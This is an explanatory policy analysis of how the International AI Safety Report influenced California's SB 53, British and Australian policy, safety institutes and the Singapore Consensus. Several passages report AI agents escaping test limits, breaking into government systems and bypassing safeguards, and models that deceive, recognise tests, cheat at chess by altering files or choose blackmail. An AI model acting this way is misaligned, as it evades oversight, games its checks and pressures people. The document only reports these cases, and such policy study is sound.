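| Describing the Report and explaining why it is a good source | 2 |
| Defining artificial general intelligence | 1 |
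| Stating the evidence dilemma | 1 |
| Describing AI's capabilities and recent progress | 4 |
| Classifying the risks and the strength of the evidence for them | 3 |

All 11 mentions are in the introduction. The recommendations come in later chapters on transparency, incident reporting and which companies a law should cover, and the writers never name the Report there. (A search for its current title would find only one of the 11, because the other ten use versions of the older title.)

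Only the evidence dilemma clearly supports a recommendation. After quoting the Report's description of it, Bommasani and colleagues write that the gaps in the evidence "motivate" their interest in public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. A government that doesn't know whether to restrict a technology can still make companies disclose what they know, which will better inform its next decision. This is a sensible response to the dilemma, but it comes from the California writers rather than the Report.

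The writers probably didn't need the Report to arrive at these recommendations, because several of them had been making similar ones for years. Their figures on secrecy in the industry come from an index of company transparency that Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had helped create. Their case for incident reporting builds on a 2023 recommendation from a federal advisory committee that some of them helped write, according to a footnote. Bommasani had also published on regulatory thresholds in 2023. They cite two 2025 papers for the general idea of policies that generate evidence, and they largely wrote one of those papers.

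Four contributors to the California Report (Bommasani, Percy Liang, Deborah Raji and Dawn Song) are also listed as contributors to the Report's January 2025 edition, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. So even a close match between the two documents could come from their shared contributors.

The International AI Safety Report was also becoming outdated by June 2025, when the final version of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out. The California report argues that the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. It relies mainly on documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described their own newest models. It cites the International AI Safety Report only once in that passage, on improvements in step-by-step reasoning.

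This first step of the route rates a 2 on the five-level scale of evidence. The writers used a specific finding to support a specific group of measures, but they would very likely have recommended those measures without it.

### From the California Report to SB 53

The second step is much better documented. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech described the version that the state Senate passed on 28 May as a whistleblower bill. The final California Report came out on 17 June, and by 8 July Wiener had amended the bill to require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for these additions. Wiener said the bill drew its recommendations from the working group.

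The text of the law supports this. AGORA's archived copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the findings in which the legislature explained its reasons. Five of these findings repeat principles from the California Report almost word for word. In one of those principles, the report called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature kept the sentence but cut "third-party evaluations".

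The bill was cut in a similar way. In July an Assembly committee proposed annual independent audits from 2030, which it described as a way to carry out the working group's recommendations. According to an 11 September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits were among several provisions dropped to address opponents' concerns.

| Recommendation in the California Report | SB 53 as enacted |
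|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices, security and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments |
| Companies should disclose how they obtain training data, and others should track how people use the models | Not required |
| Outsiders should be able to assess models, with legal protection for researchers | Companies must say how they use outside assessors, but need not use any, and researchers get no new protection |
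| Whistleblower protection could extend beyond employees and beyond breaches of the law | Covers employees who work on serious risks, even if no other law has been broken, but not contractors |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report within 15 days, and members of the public may report |
| Computing power should not be the only threshold, and thresholds should be easy to change | Combines computing power with revenue, but only the legislature can change the definitions |

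The most distinctive match concerns thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues highlight three practical considerations in choosing a threshold: how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to consider the same three points, in the same order, when it reviews the law's definitions. The bill's drafters probably didn't think of these independently.

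The California Report's influence on SB 53 therefore earns a 4. It may not deserve a 5, because much of the law has other possible sources. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. According to a press release on the California Senate's website, SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by AI companies. Wiener would probably have proposed some safety bill in 2025 even without the working group, but Newsom might have vetoed that one too.

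### What reached the law from the Report itself

Legislative staff also used the Report directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, starts by quoting the Report on both sides of the evidence dilemma. The quotation answers critics who thought the evidence was too thin to justify regulation. The analysis later cites the Report's pages on AI agents, growth in computing power, cyberattacks and loss of control.

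The staff then applied the Report's term to an earlier event, writing that Newsom's veto message had emphasised "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma". Newsom wrote that message in September 2024, four months before Bengio's team published the phrase, and the passages quoted in the analysis don't contain it. The staff had evidently started to see the California dispute in the Report's terms, which is a small but good example of conceptual use.

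Some of what the staff attribute to the Report reached them through the California Report. Their summary of the three types of risk cites the Report in a footnote but mostly follows the California Report's wording. For example, it lists "global AI research and development concentration" as a risk. The California Report uses nearly the same phrase, whereas the Report describes a global "divide" in AI research and development. Counting only footnotes would miss the California Report's role.

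One phrase can be followed all the way into the law:

1. In January 2025, Bengio's team listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and society losing control of AI, among the risks for which evidence was gradually emerging.
2. In June, Bommasani and colleagues credited the Report with the same list and shortened the last item to "loss of control".
3. In July, Wiener quoted the list in his statement on the bill and credited the working group.
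4. In September, the legislature recorded a concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whether through misuse or by malfunctioning. Its examples were "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

Malicious use and malfunctions are also two of the Report's three categories of risk. The match is distinctive enough for a 3, and the intermediate documents show how the wording passed from the Report into the law. However, the final law no longer names the Report, and neither does the synopsis of the committee's September analysis, which credits only the working group.

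The finding imposes no duties. The duties in SB 53 depend on a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Most of this resembles the definition of "critical harm" in SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before the Report's interim edition.

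The Report's influence on SB 53 can't be stronger than the weaker of the two steps connecting them, so the second step's score of 4 doesn't apply to the whole route. The Report gave Californians a respected summary of the science and a good name for their problem. It may have made the bill easier to defend, but the companies' duties would probably be the same without it.

The Report could next influence California's law through an annual review, first due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the law's definitions to reflect the scientific literature. The law doesn't specify which literature. If the department relies on the Report or on the UN panel, that should be visible in its recommendations.

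### New York, Washington and other capitals

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have safety protocols, but the dates don't fit well with the California Report having inspired it. New York's legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, five days before the final report came out. Legislators could have read the March draft, but the California Report describes a New York bill that was already under discussion and included published safety protocols and yearly audits. On this point, New York may have influenced California.

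Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 53 "mirrors" New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The California Report could therefore have influenced the final RAISE Act through SB 53. Any contribution from the International AI Safety Report would be one step further back and harder to show.

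The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act were still proposals before Congress in December 2026, so they had not yet changed national law. Investigators looking for the Report's influence on them might start with staff analyses and hearing records, because that is where the Report was named in California. A bill's final wording may keep an idea after references to its source have been removed.

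Timing limits the Report's possible influence on two other national efforts. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before anyone had proposed the Report, and the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, about three weeks before the first full edition was published. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, also before the first full edition. The interim edition could have influenced the Act, because it had been public since May and South Korea had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

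### Why Britain hasn't legislated

Before the first full edition of the Report was published, Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election, and its government published two full editions of the Report but did not pass a law imposing those rules.

In January 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan was asked what AI safeguards the government planned to introduce. He replied that data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already applied to AI, and pointed to the work of regulators and the AI Security Institute. Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces his written answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

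The lack of definite action also drew criticism. In a House of Lords debate that month, one speaker complained that companies had to prepare for possibly "heavy-handed measures" while being left "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker wanted a stronger safety institute, but one that did not impede growth.

Ministers also seem to have disagreed about what a law should do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The Report can't settle how far the rules should go, because it isn't allowed to recommend policy. It can show ministers how strong the evidence for each risk is, but not which risks matter most to voters. It also can't remove disagreement among experts. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing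 for members of Parliament, describes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Supporting the Report is also a much smaller step than legislating, because the government could commission an assessment and provide a secretariat without imposing anything on companies or asking Parliament to vote. Britain's own safety institute may have weakened the case for a law. AI companies let it test their models voluntarily, which allowed ministers to say they were already managing the risk and gave them some reason not to antagonize the companies.

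### "Guardrails for growth"

The strongest parliamentary case for a British AI law came in *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report identifies ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model before release, make companies report incidents or stop a dangerous deployment. It also recommends that AI developers have a general duty to prevent harm.

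In its summary and opening paragraphs, the committee cites its own witnesses, OECD estimates of AI's economic benefits, and a speech by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, but doesn't name the Report or the UN panel. It praises the AI Security Institute's expertise in testing and research without mentioning that the institute helps to produce an international assessment. It wants decisions about risk to draw on Britain's "world leading research, innovation and academic institutions".

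The case for legislation, as the committee introduces it, doesn't rely on either assessment. The committee's choice of sources is understandable, because it has to persuade British ministers to change the law, and a warning from MI5 probably influences them more than a summary of the literature. It can also ask its witnesses follow-up questions.

Several of the ten gaps resemble recommendations in the California Report, including independent checks on safety claims, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The resemblance is weak evidence of a connection, because these measures are now common in proposals for AI regulation. The committee also goes well beyond the California Report by asking for powers to halt a deployment.

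Twelve days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that companies use to improve AI. Burnham answered by quoting a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute wrote that AI was speeding up the development of new models, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

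The letter shows why a prime minister might have little need for the Report. The second full edition was almost ten months old, while the institute could write to him within days about the month's main worry. The institute helps run the Report, but its staff could have written the whole letter from their own work.

Burnham then called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Byrne wrote that many of Burnham's principles were in his own committee's report. Byrne may be right, but he has an obvious stake in saying so, and the only source Burnham is recorded as quoting in reply is the institute's letter.

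### Did runaway agents matter more?

Incidents involving AI agents are more likely than either assessment to have influenced British legislators. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits that the company had set for a test. This escape is the first concern in a letter that the Commons science committee sent to the AI minister on 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The letter also mentions agents that broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee says these incidents have damaged public trust, which is central to its argument for regulation.

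However, the incidents can't explain everything. SB 53 became law ten months before the July escape, and New York's bill had passed even earlier. In Britain, members of the House of Lords debated AI regulation in January and again on 4 June, when the minister Baroness Lloyd replied for the government (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so there was already interest in a law. The issue became more urgent after July, but that too has other possible causes. Britain got a new prime minister during the year, and by November Byrne was describing AI that improves AI as the urgent debate of the past month.

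The committee's list of gaps is a further clue to what influenced it. An escape from a test environment would naturally lead to demands for better containment, controls on models inside companies and compulsory incident reporting, and the list includes all three. But the committee also wants clearer rules on who pays for harm, and stronger safeguards before companies release model weights, which they can never recall. The escape does much less to explain these concerns, so they must have come from somewhere else. Possible sources include both assessments, the committee's witnesses, other countries' laws and years of academic work.

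Legislators can also use an incident and an assessment together. For example, they could have cited the July escape to show that the danger was real, and the Report's February finding on models that recognise tests to argue that passing a test proves little. Byrne's committee doesn't make that connection in its summary, which presents the incidents on their own.

The assessments may be better suited to the committee's next subject. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. An international assessment has an advantage over a letter from a British institute when the governments negotiating a treaty distrust one another's experts. The written submissions should show whether anyone makes use of that advantage.

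## Have government strategies and safety institutes taken up the findings?

A government can act on an assessment without passing a law, for example by paying for research or changing what its safety institute tests. The clearest case so far is in Australia, where a minister cited the Report in July 2026 to explain a government research project. Elsewhere, the link between the Report and government action is weaker. Several safety institutes are older than the Report, and some supply it with evidence or staff, so when an institute and the Report agree, it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

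### Six governments

The table takes one plan or founding decision from each of six governments, including some with little obvious reason to cite either assessment.

| Government | Plan or decision | Connection with an assessment | Money, institution or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Names the Report once, as work to which Australia contributes | A safety institute, for which ministers gave other reasons |
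| Canada | Safety institute, announced April 2024 | Unlikely, because the interim edition came out a month later | C$50 million over five years |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Came out 16 days before the first full edition | Advice to keep expanding the existing institute |
| India | Safety institute, announced 30 January 2025 | No evidence found, and the government had consulted companies about it in October 2024 | An institute that will use Indian data |
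| China | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Supports creating the UN panel, which had no findings yet | None |
| United States | America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Does not mention the Report | More testing work for the American centre |

No budget, institution or rule in these cases clearly resulted from an assessment. Timing is part of the reason. The British plan came out before the full edition was published, so it could have drawn only on the interim edition or on drafts.

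The American plan orders much of the same work without citing the Report. It directs the Commerce Department's AI centre to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which are also among the Report's main subjects. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, covers the risk of humans losing control of AI, as the Report does, but the framework's first version did so a year earlier, before either full edition of the Report. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 call for a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, and an international summary can supply only part of that evidence.

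### Australia's plan and its institute

Australia is a good test of whether close contact with an assessment is enough to change a government's strategy, because its industry department publishes a summary of each edition of the Report and names the Australians who contributed.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) mentions the Report once in 37 pages, in a part about international partnerships near the end. According to the plan, involvement in the Report lets Australia "offer evidence and insights" to others. In this description, Australia influences the Report. The plan uses none of the Report's findings, although it cites plenty of other evidence, mostly on adoption and investment, such as Anthropic's data on where people use its chatbot and a property consultancy's ranking of countries for data centre investment. The plan's reference list also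 omits the Report.

The plan's main safety measure is a new AI Safety Institute. Ministers had announced it on 25 November 2025, the day the Report's Second Key Update came out. The timing may be a coincidence, since the announcement also fell in Australia's National AI Week and the ministers didn't refer to the Report. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that AI was changing quickly and affected every part of government, that regulators needed technical support, and that Australians should be able to use the technology with confidence.

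Australia's earlier commitments explain the institute better than the Key Update does. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and joined an international network of safety institutes without having one of its own. UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, described the announcement as confirming that commitment. ATSE, an academy of engineers and scientists, claimed some credit in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), noting that it had recommended such an institute. It had published that recommendation only a week earlier, which was probably too late to matter unless ministers had seen a draft.

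*Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the government promised the institute A$29.9 million but did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had been exploring a year earlier. According to the department, Australia's temporary AI expert group, which had advised ministers on those guardrails, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Its members therefore knew both the international evidence and the domestic proposal well, but the government still chose to rely on existing laws.

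### A minister cites the Report

The Report played a larger part once the institute was running. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton said the second edition had found evidence for risks once considered theoretical. He said advanced models were showing early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. He used this to explain why CSIRO, the national science agency, was studying how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems, with support from the new institute and British partners.

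This rates a 2 on the five-level scale because an official used a specific finding to support a specific measure. A higher grade would need evidence from before the project began, and Charlton spoke when it was already under way. Most of his examples also came from outside the Report. He described a boat-racing program from 2016 that drove in circles to collect points, a model that cheated at chess by altering the game's files, and a company's stress test in which a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials. The Report added the authority of an international group to these vivid examples.

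One passage also suggests conceptual use. Charlton said that governments have to act on some risks before anyone can fully prove them, since a government that waits for conclusive proof may have left it too late. This is one side of the evidence dilemma, though he did not use that term.

The institute's research partners may have steered the government towards subjects in the Report. CSIRO employs Australia's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel. The institute's other announced project, on what happens when many AI agents interact, is with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation that contributed to both full editions. But it is at least as likely that Australia has few AI safety specialists, and that the government and Bengio's team went to the same ones.

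The UN panel's preliminary report was about a week old at the time. Academics at the ADM+S Centre cited the panel's concerns about concentrated power and inequality in a commentary on the new institute. Charlton did not mention the report.

The department's web pages are poor evidence of when its officials read anything. Its summary of the edition by Bengio and colleagues carries a publication date of February 2025, a year too early. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) is dated July 2025 but uses a name that the international network adopted only that December, so someone evidently wrote or revised the page later.

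### Where the institutes came from, and why their names changed

Australia was late to set up an institute. Britain and the United States founded theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024, all before the interim edition of the Report. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre in May 2024. India announced an institute one day after the first full edition, and France created its own a day later. These two cases are the most consistent with the Report having had influence, but the Paris summit probably explains their timing. Governments rarely design an institute in two days, and the summit, which France hosted and India co-chaired, was less than two weeks away.

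Politics influenced later changes to the institutes more than either assessment did. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, about two weeks after publishing the first full edition. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Observers took this to mean that it would not work on bias. Bengio's team also dropped that subject, but a year later, so if the two decisions are connected, the institute's came first.

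In July 2026 the British government abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may help explain why the prime minister was quoting the institute's letters by November.

The American body has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when the Commerce Department also assigned it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the White House told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The term did not come from the Report, whose subject is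 general-purpose AI.

CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes how the institutes' international network also changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from their own institutes' names. The wish to keep the Americans comfortable therefore probably explains the new focus better than the Report does, although Bengio's team had repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in how researchers evaluate AI.

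The American centre hosted the network's San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, stated that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's ongoing efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### Do the institutes study what the Report says is missing?

Bengio's team points out both weak and strong evidence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), for example, summarises two problems: outsiders struggle to verify companies' safety commitments, and safeguards against misuse still fail under sophisticated attack. Institutes are working on these and other problems that the Report describes.

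| Problem in the Report | Work by safety institutes | Does anyone link the work to the Report? |
|---|---|---|
| Models can tell a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities | British guidance on evaluation gaps and the network's guide to best practice, both from 2026 | No evidence found |
| Safeguards fail against skilled attackers | British tests that found biological weapons risks before a model's launch, in time for repairs | No evidence found |
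| Outsiders can't easily verify companies' claims | Voluntary agreements that give institutes access to models | No evidence found |
| Methods for testing AI agents are immature | Joint exercises by several institutes | No evidence found |
| People may be unable to oversee very capable systems | CSIRO's project in Australia | Yes, in Charlton's speech |

The British institute's main subjects closely match the Report's, but the institute chose them before the Report existed. When the government launched it in November 2023, its priorities were AI abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Charlton summarises its May 2025 research agenda as covering cyber misuse, "dual-use science", autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Most of these subjects continue the 2023 priorities.

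The Report could more plausibly have influenced narrower choices. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their most advanced models. The topic is close to the second edition's finding that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, but the institute's staff could have found the problem in their own tests.

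### The joint tests

The network has run joint exercises since November 2024, in which several institutes test the same kinds of systems and compare their methods. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The subject was an obvious one for Japan and Singapore, with or without an international report, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese or Malay.

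The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and another covered cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute's list of nine participants does not include the United States.

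The Report may have influenced the exercise, since its first full edition had discussed the risks of agents six months earlier. This timing is weak evidence, though, because companies were releasing agents rapidly that year and any testing body would have wanted to examine them. The British institute says the exercise built on the two before it and aimed to develop common practices for testing agents.

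Singapore and South Korea later ran their own test of whether agents leak data, using 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Singapore AISI's page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that agents could finish a task correctly and still mishandle the data. A test that checks only whether the task was completed would therefore pass an unsafe agent. A future edition of the Report could cite this as new evidence, in which case the institutes would be influencing the Report.

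### The Singapore Consensus

The Report may not recommend policies, but others can turn its list of unknowns into research tasks. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, are unusually precise about what they took from the Report:

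- **Scope.** They concentrate on general-purpose AI and follow the Report's definition of it.
- **Structure.** They credit the Report with inspiring their "defence-in-depth" model of layered safeguards, which groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.
- **Content.** They drew research proposals from the Report and linked their chapter on risk assessment to the matching chapter in it.

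The Report's contribution to the Consensus deserves a 4, because the Consensus describes that contribution and its text supports the description. But the Consensus is a research agenda that no government has to follow. It also drew on many other sources and lists 13 of them alongside the Report, including work by the British institute, NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio sat on the planning committee, and one of the writing coordinators worked for the Report. Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed in a personal capacity.

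Singapore has done the most with the Consensus. It held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, helped write the update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for secure access so outsiders can run them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

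The second meeting also made "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, a separate research area. According to its document, a growing number of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. The British institute had put societal resilience in its research agenda a year earlier, so here too it may have been ahead of the document.

Institutes that changed their plans because of the Consensus are much harder to find. The British agenda came out within weeks of the first meeting, too soon for the Consensus to have shaped much of it. The tests of agents by Singapore and South Korea fit the Consensus's priorities, but they also follow naturally from the network's third exercise. The Consensus may have helped officials and researchers from rival countries agree on what they were already doing. That would have some value, since both meetings included Chinese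 and American researchers.

Some of the remaining problems are about putting existing methods into use rather than doing more research. The 2026 Consensus describes the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main difficulty is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards. More generally, it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

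The two editions also describe the Report as "backed by" governments, 33 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, although none has formally endorsed its findings. A finance ministry could easily read "backed by" as meaning that they had.

### Evidence that travels in a circle

Institutes can supply the Report with evidence and later cite the Report in support of their own work. The British institute is the clearest case, because it also helps to run the Report's secretariat. The circle has three steps:

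1. The institute tests AI models and publishes the results.
2. The Report's writers cite those results together with other research.
3. The institute, or a minister who wants to fund it, cites the Report as an independent reason for more testing.

The AI Security Institute recently found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The next edition of the Report could easily cite this result, and a British minister could then quote the Report to justify more work on open models. The institute and the Report would not be independent sources in that case, because both would be relying on the same measurement.

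Australia takes part in the same exchange. Ministers announced in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (Ayres and Charlton) that the two countries' institutes would share information about risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research. Australian staff can therefore get British findings directly, months before an edition of the Report includes them. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes its engagement with the Report and the network as helping Australia to remain "informed, credible and connected". Only being informed depends on what the Report finds, since the other two benefits come from participating.

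The circularity is not a fault in itself. The British institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, which few academics can do. Bengio's team can check this work against other research and, by citing it, pass it on to governments that have no laboratory of their own. The Report may well matter more to those governments than to Britain, which already has the evidence.

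Because the British institute supplies material to the Report, agreement between the two is little evidence that the Report influenced the institute. Better evidence would come from institutes that contribute little to the Report, and from findings that originated elsewhere. A dated work plan would be especially useful if it showed that an institute in Japan, South Korea or Kenya had added a test after an edition came out because of a gap named in the Report. Charlton's speech is the closest example so far, but he was explaining a project that had already started.

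## Which words and ideas have spread from the assessments?

"Evidence dilemma" is the clearest example of a phrase that has spread from the Report. Bengio's team published it in January 2025, the UN panel used it in July 2026, and three researchers used it on 4 December 2026 in a post on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. The phrase lost part of its meaning as it spread. The terms "general-purpose AI" and "defence-in-depth" are older than the Report, as is much of its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although readers may associate them all with the Report.

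A term can affect policy even when nobody cites its source, because the words officials use largely decide what they think the problem is and what evidence they need, before anyone has proposed a rule. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, for example, officials who call this a malfunction will group it with other technical failures and ask the developer how often the model makes such mistakes, while officials who call it misleading advertising will ask what the company promised its customers.

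### The evidence dilemma

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, came close to the idea. It warned that regulators might not keep pace with the technology, and that policymakers would have to judge how cautious to be about ambiguous risks. But the phrase does not appear in its executive summary or introduction.

The full edition, which the UK government published eight months later, includes the "evidence dilemma" in its key findings. One of its examples is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for good data on cheating would have acted too late, but rewriting all its exams at the first rumour might have wasted the effort.

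Later writers kept the name but changed what it covers:

| Text | Why there is a dilemma | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report, January 2025 | AI can advance in sudden leaps | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or unable to reduce the risk at all |
| The Report, February 2026 | Evidence is slow to emerge and hard to assess | Ineffective or even harmful measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable |
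| UN panel, July 2026 | Evidence lags behind AI development | None given | It may be too late to decide |
| UN News, July 2026 | Governments need data before they regulate | None given | The technology may have moved on |
| OECD.AI post, December 2026 | Tests predict real use poorly, and companies know more than governments | None given, beyond having limited information | It may be too late to prevent harm |

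The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a dilemma in its executive summary but gives only one side of it, that evidence may arrive too late. The dilemma as described is therefore mostly a reason to act quickly. The report's web page drops the word "dilemma" and refers to a "crucial evidence challenge". Xinhua repeated that wording from the panel's press release, so its readers got the warning about delay but not the word "dilemma" or the opposite warning about acting too early.

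UN News (2026) kept the phrase but attributed it to unnamed "experts". Its version could discourage regulation, since a government may see little point in writing rules for a technology that will soon change. Advocates and opponents of regulation can therefore each cite a version that supports their position.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) restore the choice between acting and waiting in their OECD.AI post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* They write that policymakers must either act on limited information or risk waiting for data that come too late. They don't mention the possible downsides of early action, and they argue that uncertainty is no reason to postpone decisions. They recommend a guide that advises governments to make society less vulnerable, stop harms from spreading and stay able to adapt, and so rely less on predicting each risk.

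Régis and colleagues link to the Report one paragraph before they use the phrase, but only as a source on gaps in the evidence. They very probably still got the phrase from the Report, because Lee Tiedrich has been a Senior Adviser to every edition, and Mila, which helps run the Report's secretariat, supported the guide. The post does not show that the OECD has adopted the term, because a disclaimer above it says that the opinions are its authors' own.

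The idea itself is much older. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, change is slow and expensive. The UN panel's version is closer to Collingridge's than to the Report's, because he thought the early difficulty was ignorance, rather than the harm a mistaken rule could do. A government that fears acting too late may therefore not have got the idea from the Report, and an investigator can trace only the name and the Report's particular pair of dangers.

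Almost everyone known to have used the name had some connection with the Report. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, Tiedrich advises him, and four contributors to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy also contributed to the Report. The clearest exception is the staff of the California legislature, whose analysis of SB 53 is the only one of these documents used in making a law. So far the name has spread much more among people who write about AI policy than among those who decide it.

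### Three kinds of risk

The Report's division of risks dates from the interim edition, which grouped 13 risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This adapted a scheme in the British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and listed "cross-cutting risk factors" separately. The interim edition also has a separate list with that name, which is a fairly distinctive match.

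The main change was to replace "loss of control" with the broader "malfunctions". That category covers both an AI system that escapes human control and a chatbot that gets a legal question wrong. Grouping them makes the more speculative danger look like an extreme case of a familiar problem, which may help persuade sceptics. It also makes better engineering seem like the remedy for both.

Officials would need different evidence for each category of risk, and would turn to different people for it. For malicious use, they would look at real attacks and at whether a model gives criminals abilities they lacked. For malfunctions, they would need tests of the model, and would mostly have to ask its developer for them. Systemic risks come from many people using many systems, so officials would need employment figures or surveys, and may find no single company to hold responsible.

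The division has had limited success outside the Report. The findings of California's SB 53 mention malicious use and malfunctions, but the EU's Code of Practice sorts risks by the interests they threaten. The UN panel arranged its findings by domain, such as the economy or human rights. At least five of its 40 members, including Bengio, had worked on the Report and must have known its division, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the panel's choice. Arranging findings by domain probably suits ministries better, because a health ministry can turn straight to the findings on health.

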